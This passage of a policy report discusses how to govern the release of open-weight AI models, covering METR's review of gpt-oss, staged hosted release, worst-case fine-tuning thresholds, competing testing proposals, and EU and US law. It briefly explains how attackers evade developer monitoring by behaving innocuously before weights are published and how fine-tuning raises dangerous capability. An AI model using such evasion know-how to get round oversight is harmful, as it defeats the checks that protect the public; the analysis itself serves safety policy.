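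METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones.

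Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing standard, using its own framework and without external oversight. The claim about oversight is a little too strong, since METR and SecureBio checked parts of the work, though neither could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability with no comparable tests. The study deserves credit as well as criticism, because OpenAI published reasoning that critics could challenge, while its competitors gave them much less to examine.

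### Hosting first, publishing later

A developer can learn things from real users that it would not think to test. In a staged release, it first limits access to a small group or offers the model through its own servers, watches for misuse, and publishes the weights later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and Z.ai did it with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai had outside security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered it through a programming interface. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.ai co-wrote that document, so this is the company's own account.

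During the hosted stage, the developer has nearly all the powers of central monitoring and can still decide not to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that it could also sell fine-tuning without restricting the training examples. Customers with bad intentions would then have little reason to disguise their examples, so the developer would see what they wanted the model to do.

How much it learns depends on how long it waits. Suppose that a serious kind of misuse occurs $r$ times a week on average, that the developer detects a share $d$ of cases, and that cases occur independently. The chance of detecting at least one in $T$ weeks is

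$$1 - e^{-rdT}$$

If such misuse happens once every ten weeks and the developer detects half the cases, it has about a 10% chance of detecting one within two weeks, the delay that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3, and about a 73% chance within six months. The misuse and detection rates here are invented, and the real ones are probably lower for biological weapons. Two weeks is long enough to notice common abuse and for security partners to run their tests, but too short to learn much about rare attacks.

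An attacker who knows that the weights will soon be public can also defeat the arrangement by asking nothing suspicious until then. And the hosted stage can't show what people will do once they can work on the model unobserved.

After publishing the weights, the developer keeps what it has learned but can no longer act on every copy. It can use the recorded attacks to train a safety classifier and publish that with the model, which helps honest companies. It can also warn software makers about flaws users found. But it will learn of new misuse only if an inference host, a victim or somebody studying published variants reports it. Staged release therefore provides some of the benefit of monitoring before the developer irreversibly publishes the weights, but does little about attacks people invent later.

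Casper and colleagues also discuss a halfway stage in which users download most of a model while a few layers remain on the developer's server, so the developer could still cut off access. However, the two parts would have to exchange data for every word the model writes, which slows it down, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

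### Setting the threshold

Many AI companies have published safety policies that work as if-then commitments, as Zhang explains. If a model reaches a certain level of ability in a field such as biology, the company must apply safeguards it chose beforehand. The company may limit access to verified users if the model passes a lower threshold, and may rule out any public release if it passes a higher one.

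Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that an open-weight model should meet a stricter threshold than a hosted one. The provider of a hosted model can count on its filters and bans to absorb some of the danger, and can judge the model with those safeguards running. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge the worst version that somebody else could make. If $C(m)$ is the score of a modified version $m$ on a test of dangerous ability, and an attacker can spend at most $B$ on modifying the model, the score that matters is

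$$C_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\text{cost}(m)\, \le\, B} C(m)$$

Nobody can try every modification, so tests like OpenAI's show only the highest score the researchers reached. The true maximum may be higher, which is a good reason to set the threshold well below the level that would be disastrous.

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to selected users, and should not release a red one. If a published model later turns out to be red, others can only prepare for the consequences.

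The zones depend on where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it enables, and how well society could withstand the harm. By this reasoning, the same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and too dangerous in one that doesn't. But a developer can't publish weights in only one country, so the decision should probably depend most on the least prepared countries. Concordia AI and Z.AI give no formula for combining the four factors and call instead for holistic judgement. METR found the same answer unsatisfying when it came from OpenAI.

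They also want developers to review total risk periodically, to catch small increases that add up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for the same reason.

### Four proposals

Proposals to base release rules on tested capability differ considerably in who would do the testing and what would follow from the results. The table includes *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank.

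| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | If a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2026 | All sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Not specified | Not specified |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI, November 2026 | Open-weight models near the frontier | The developer, with outside audits for the strongest | The developer suspends the release |
| Özcan and colleagues, July 2025 | Advanced open-weight models | Developers, using standards that public safety institutes help to write | Only vetted researchers get access, or nobody does |
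| Manhattan Institute, October 2026 | Models from US companies that want an exemption from antitrust law | Independent evaluators | The weights stay private until the model passes |

Of the first three proposals, only Amodei's would make testing compulsory from the start. In his July statement for Anthropic, he proposes testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he supports industry proposals that exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The same test could lead to different verdicts for hosted and open-weight models, because only a hosted model can rely on a classifier. A strict version of his plan would therefore restrict Anthropic's open competitors more than Anthropic.

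Concordia AI and Z.ai leave most of the work and the final decision to the developer. That suits Z.ai, whose business depends on publishing strong models. But they accept that some models should stay private, which is a significant concession for Z.ai.

Özcan and colleagues offer the most detail on access short of full publication. They suggest that approved researchers could download a dangerous but scientifically valuable model, much as they obtain medical data from UK Biobank. This would require excellent security. If 500 institutions held copies and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. They also suggest letting researchers experiment on a model inside a controlled environment without receiving its weights, which avoids that problem but keeps the developer in charge.

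The Manhattan Institute proposes using tests to require publication, while the other plans use them mainly to decide when to withhold a model. American AI companies want legal permission to cooperate against security threats such as distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule once the models passed the tests.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code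 acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and stresses safeguards and documentation beforehand.

The Act's trigger is a measure of computing, which is easier to check than ability but only loosely related to danger. The Act also does not set a level of tested ability above which a developer must keep its weights private. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, but that would work far better for a hosted model than for one that people have already downloaded. Developers must also report incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model may never hear of them. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can take on legal duties as its new provider, but an anonymous criminal is unlikely to comply with them.

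In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them yet. That was reasonable because researchers had little evidence of added risk. Since then, open-weight models have become much better at hacking, and the leading ones now come mostly from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and complains that Washington has paid surprisingly little attention to the question. American restrictions on publishing would now not cover most of the strongest models.

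On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models so that the government could oversee them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Two days later, two members of Congress published a draft law with more specific duties. It would apply to developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would have to publish a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

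The revenue limit spares small companies the expense of an audit, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up with $50 million in sales could publish a highly capable model without one, while a large company would need an audit for a hosted model it could switch off.

In August the administration reportedly decided not to test Chinese open-weight models, although CAISI had already examined several. If so, the government chose to learn less about the models an attacker would most likely turn to after being blocked by an American provider. Hospitals and software companies could use test results to learn what to prepare for, even though a published model can't be recalled.

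The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in early September, would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but a rule based on tested capability would catch dangerous American models that warnings based on nationality would miss.

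### Models that become more dangerous after release

A published model's weights stay the same, but attackers' methods improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple software around gpt-oss and a small set of training examples, none of which involved previously unknown flaws in real programs. They also left out documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data and that an attacker might put back. Better software, cheaper computing or new training data can raise $C_{\text{worst}}$ years after the test.

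The machine learning professor David Krueger raised a broader objection in February 2026. He told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang quotes him. Anthropic ran into this problem the same month when, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

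A release rule has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If a developer may publish unless someone shows that a model is dangerous, gaps in the tests will let some dangerous models through. If the developer must first show that the model is safe, it may never be able to publish a strong one. Since nobody can reverse a mistaken release of open weights, there is a good case for requiring more evidence from open-weight developers as the possible harm grows. That case is weak for a small model that only writes emails.

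### Auditors, costs and competitors

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants it to pass its release tests. Outside auditors would help, but under the American draft developers hire their own, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Public bodies such as CAISI or the UK institute could avoid that conflict by testing models themselves and publishing the thresholds in advance. They would need enough staff and computing power to fine-tune a model for harmful uses as thoroughly as its developer could.

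Thorough tests are also expensive, and a fixed cost is harder on small companies. A $2 million test would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 20% at one with $10 million. Exempting models with little dangerous capability would remove most of this burden. The exemption would not help a small company that built a strong model, and publicly funded testing might be the only fair solution in that case.

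Release rules could favour companies that already sell hosted models, even if testing were free. Because programming skill is also useful for hacking, a threshold on hacking ability could permanently prevent the best programming models from being released as open weights. Hosted providers would then face less competition in programming, the use for which customers pay the most. Regular reviews could reduce this advantage by letting developers release a model once software makers had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

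### Developers outside the rules

If American and European companies hold back their strongest weights while others publish equally capable ones, attackers will use those instead. Holding back would still cause some delay, because someone else has to build the model, but it might shift customers to developers who test less. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

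Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers would accept limits. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 and helped write rules under which some models would stay private. Concordia AI and Z.ai also note that China's cybersecurity standards committee has called for model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and prohibited uses. But these are steps by one company and advice from one committee. Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba could still publish the kind of model Z.ai had judged too dangerous to release, and an attacker would need only one of them to do so.
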